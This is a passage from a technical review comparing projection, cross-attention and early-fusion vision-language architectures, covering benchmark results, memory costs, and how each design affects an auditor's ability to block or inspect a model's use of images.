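In a more recent comparison, *CASA*, Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) connected Helium1-2B, a text-only language model, to the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL. One version received image tokens in its text sequence, and the other had cross-attention layers. They trained both on the same public data and updated the language model's weights.

| Benchmark | Projection | Cross-attention |
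|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 80.0 | 75.9 |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| DocVQA (documents) | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| GQA (objects and relations) | 54.0 | 54.3 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 64.6 | 66.2 |

Across all nine benchmarks, cross-attention scored 1.5% lower on average, with the largest losses on charts and infographics. The gap had looked much wider in published models. For example, the cross-attention model mPLUG-Owl3 scored only 59.2 on ChartQA with 8 billion parameters. Since Böhle and colleagues' model did far better with a language model a quarter of that size, much of the older gap probably came from differences in training.

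Converting an existing model lowered performance more. The researchers took Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a projection model, and trained only new cross-attention layers and the last four blocks of the encoder. Scores fell by 6.8% on average, and the InfographicVQA score dropped from 75.1 to 57.4. Training for longer, or training more of the model, might recover some of the loss.

Cross-attention also saves a lot of memory, because the image tokens never join the text's stored keys and values. Training the Helium model took 33 GB on one GPU, compared with 63 GB for the projection version. In a test that simulated live video captioning, the cross-attention version used 6 GB and handled 6.8 frames per second, while the projection version used 30 GB and handled 1.2. A developer of a live video system might therefore choose cross-attention to save money and also get the better audit point.

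Projection models can save memory by compressing the image, which also reduces the number of connections an auditor has to watch. When Böhle and colleagues compressed 1,156 image tokens to 128, the text had about a ninth as many connections to the image, and the average score fell from 69.8 to 63.8. The loss was 11.5 points on charts and documents but only 2.8 on general questions. Laurençon and colleagues had found that compressing 729 tokens to 64 raised scores by 8.5 points, but they used frozen components and benchmarks with fewer dense documents. Compression looks like a reasonable way to reduce the number of connections to audit for photographs, but it seems to hurt performance much more on documents.

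### How each difference affects the cut

Böhle and colleagues break the step from cross-attention to token insertion into five changes. They were interested in speed and accuracy, but the changes also affect how easily an auditor can block the model's access to the image.

| Change from plain cross-attention | Consequence for the cut | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Share matrices with the ordinary attention layers | same size, but no separate matrices to switch off | slightly lower accuracy |
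| Let text attend to the image and recent text in one softmax | same size, but setting the layer's output to zero also removes text information | similar accuracy, slower |
| Replace some ordinary attention layers instead of adding new ones | smaller if fewer layers read the image | slightly lower accuracy, faster |
| Update the image tokens inside the language model | same size, but their content changes from layer to layer | average up from 54.7 to 56.0 in a small test, much more training memory |
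| Let text attend to all earlier images | larger with every image | better on video, more memory |

The third change was a smaller cut. Cross-attention replaced every fourth ordinary attention layer instead of every second, which halved the number of connections to the image and lowered the average score from 66.4 to 65.3. Having fewer connections matters mainly to an auditor who wants to inspect them, since closing all the layers is easy in either version.

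The fourth change passes image tokens through feed-forward networks and lets them attend to earlier tokens, as in a projection design. With the feed-forward networks alone, each token would still contain information only from its image. Attention also lets it take in text and earlier pictures, so an auditor who patched an image token could no longer assume that it carried only visual information from that picture.

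For video, Böhle and colleagues kept the cut small by letting text attend directly only to the latest frame. The converted Qwen model retained information from earlier frames through the marker token after each image. This token attends to its own frame in the cross-attention layers, and later text can attend to the token in the ordinary layers. With up to 180 frames, the model scored 3.9% below the original Qwen2.5-VL on average.

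To block a video's influence, an auditor therefore has to turn off the cross-attention layers from the first frame onward. But once the next frame arrives, an earlier frame can affect the answer only through its marker token and any text that followed it. The attention mask enforces this restriction, so fine-tuning can't open a direct path to an old frame. Chameleon's single-token channel is less reliable, because a short round of fine-tuning removed the model's dependence on it.

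### Would removing the encoder be cheaper?

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models to compare what they call early and late fusion. Their "late fusion" has a separate encoder in front of the language model, so in terms of where image information flows it is a projection design, not a cross-attention one. Their early-fusion models turn image patches into tokens with one linear layer. They trained both kinds from scratch on images and text, and fitted the loss with

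$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in the language model, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the lowest loss that more of either could reach. *A*, *B*, α and β are fitted numbers. In both designs, the loss fell in proportion to about $C^{-0.049}$, where *C* is training compute, or roughly 3% for each doubling. After fine-tuning, early-fusion models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6 on visual tasks, and those with an encoder averaged 46.8. The early-fusion models also trained faster and used less memory.

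Brown and colleagues reached a different result in November 2026. Their models without an encoder needed about three times as much compute to match those with one. In one comparison using a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the version without an encoder averaged 39.0 on visual questions, and the version with one averaged 44.4. On text and charts, they scored 25.2 and 38.2. Making the language model larger by the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters did not help.

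Brown and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. Shukor and colleagues may have trained their encoder with too low a learning rate, and they averaged the loss over text and images, which can hide a visual weakness. The averaging is a persuasive explanation for the loss curves, but it doesn't explain the scores on visual tasks after fine-tuning, whereas a poorly trained encoder could explain both.

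If Brown and colleagues are right, removing the encoder has a large downside, and it does little to make an audit easier because the text still has as many connections to each image token as in a projection design. They matched the encoder by giving image tokens their own parameters in the first eight layers, scoring 45.0 in the version that added only feed-forward networks. But switching those parameters off would not cut off the image, because the image tokens also pass through the shared layers.

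### Can architecture make circuits more compact?

Text-only models offer some evidence that an architectural choice can make a network easier to study. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. In Pythia, each attention head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. Its 7B version has 28 query heads and four sets of keys and values per layer, so seven heads share each set.

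Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, until 80% of the model's performance on a task was gone.

| Task | Heads disabled in Pythia | Heads disabled in Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the right one of two names in a sentence | 2–5 | 1 |
| Continue a repeated sequence | 22–28 in the two larger models | 2–6 |
| Recall facts that all models in the family knew | 50–135 | 1 |

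The counts may not be comparable, because disabling one shared set of values in Qwen2.5-7B affects seven query heads at once. If the six steps needed for the repeated sequence each disabled a different set, they affected 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. The Qwen circuits could then look compact largely because each step removes more of the network.

In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head for names and facts was in the very first layer. Disabling a random head in a middle layer did no damage, but that doesn't show that the first-layer head is specific to the task. That head may instead prepare text for all the later layers, since Palacios and colleagues found that language performance almost collapsed when text tokens skipped a few early layers. Testing the same head on unrelated tasks would help distinguish these explanations. The paper is also inconsistent about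 the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which loses its facts after one step in the table but after eight in the text.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and calls for matched models with and without grouped-query attention. The study is therefore only weak evidence that architecture can affect interpretability, and it provides no evidence about images. The case for cross-attention layers is stronger because it follows from how the model is connected, whatever its weights. But it covers only the ability to cut off the image, and a gate that is easy to close doesn't make the computation it controls compact.

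### What developers use now

Developers of current open-weight models have mostly chosen other designs. Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and the Gemma 4 models are projection designs, except Gemma 4 12B, which is an early-fusion design. *Youtu-VL 2.0* describes a dedicated vision encoder in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a perception encoder in Muse Glimmer. This fits a projection design, although an encoder could also feed cross-attention layers. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), Inkling projects images, sound and text into one shared space, where the language model processes them together. The card calls the component that handles image patches an "encoder", although the company released the model as "encoder-free".

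Early fusion looks more common than it is because the label is used loosely. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards early fusion and counts Kimi K2.5 and Google's Gemini among the examples. The research firm SemiAnalysis cites the same kind of label for Qwen3.5. However, K2.5 and Qwen3.5 both have a vision encoder.

Some newer components also complicate the standard tests. According to Kimi, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. These layers have no separate weight for each pair of tokens, so the usual attention knockout works only in the other 24. An auditor could keep image tokens out of a layer's running summary, but that would hide them from all later tokens at once.

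Activation patching becomes harder too. In most transformers, replacing a token's state at one layer replaces everything that later layers can read at that position. The model's announcement (Kimi, 2026) describes Attention Residuals, a mechanism that selectively retrieves representations from different depths. A later layer might therefore retrieve the original information from a layer before the patch, so an auditor would have to replace those earlier representations as well.

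Less is public about the closed models. A ranking in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists the type and parameter counts of the open models but has dashes in those columns for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* give short overviews of its models, including one for Gemini 4 Argon updated in October 2026. Even with a complete account of the fusion design, an outside auditor would only know where to look.

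### What outsiders can test

Attention knockout, activation patching and linear probes require the weights or special access to the model's internal states. A customer who sends pictures and questions to a closed model usually gets back only text, perhaps with some token probabilities.

Even with open weights, a model may be too large for an auditor to run. Palacios and colleagues closed cross-attention layers in a model with 90 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators. Thinking Machines Lab lists a minimum of 2 terabytes of GPU memory for the full version of Inkling and 600 gigabytes for a compressed one. An auditor could study a smaller open model of the same design instead, but would have to assume that the results apply to the larger one.

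Outside auditors of closed models can only work through the input. They can remove the picture, swap it for another, edit one object, or send the same request again to measure randomness. These tests can show that the answer depends on a particular detail, which may be all that some users need. If a model's diagnosis stays the same after a finding is removed from an X-ray, the user learns something important without knowing anything about the network. But these tests can't show which path carried the information or whether the model has a fallback route.

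A developer could give auditors more access without releasing the weights by letting them request interventions and see the resulting probabilities. A cross-attention design would make this fairly simple, because the developer could offer switches for cross-attention at chosen layers or text tokens. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer's software had made the requested change.
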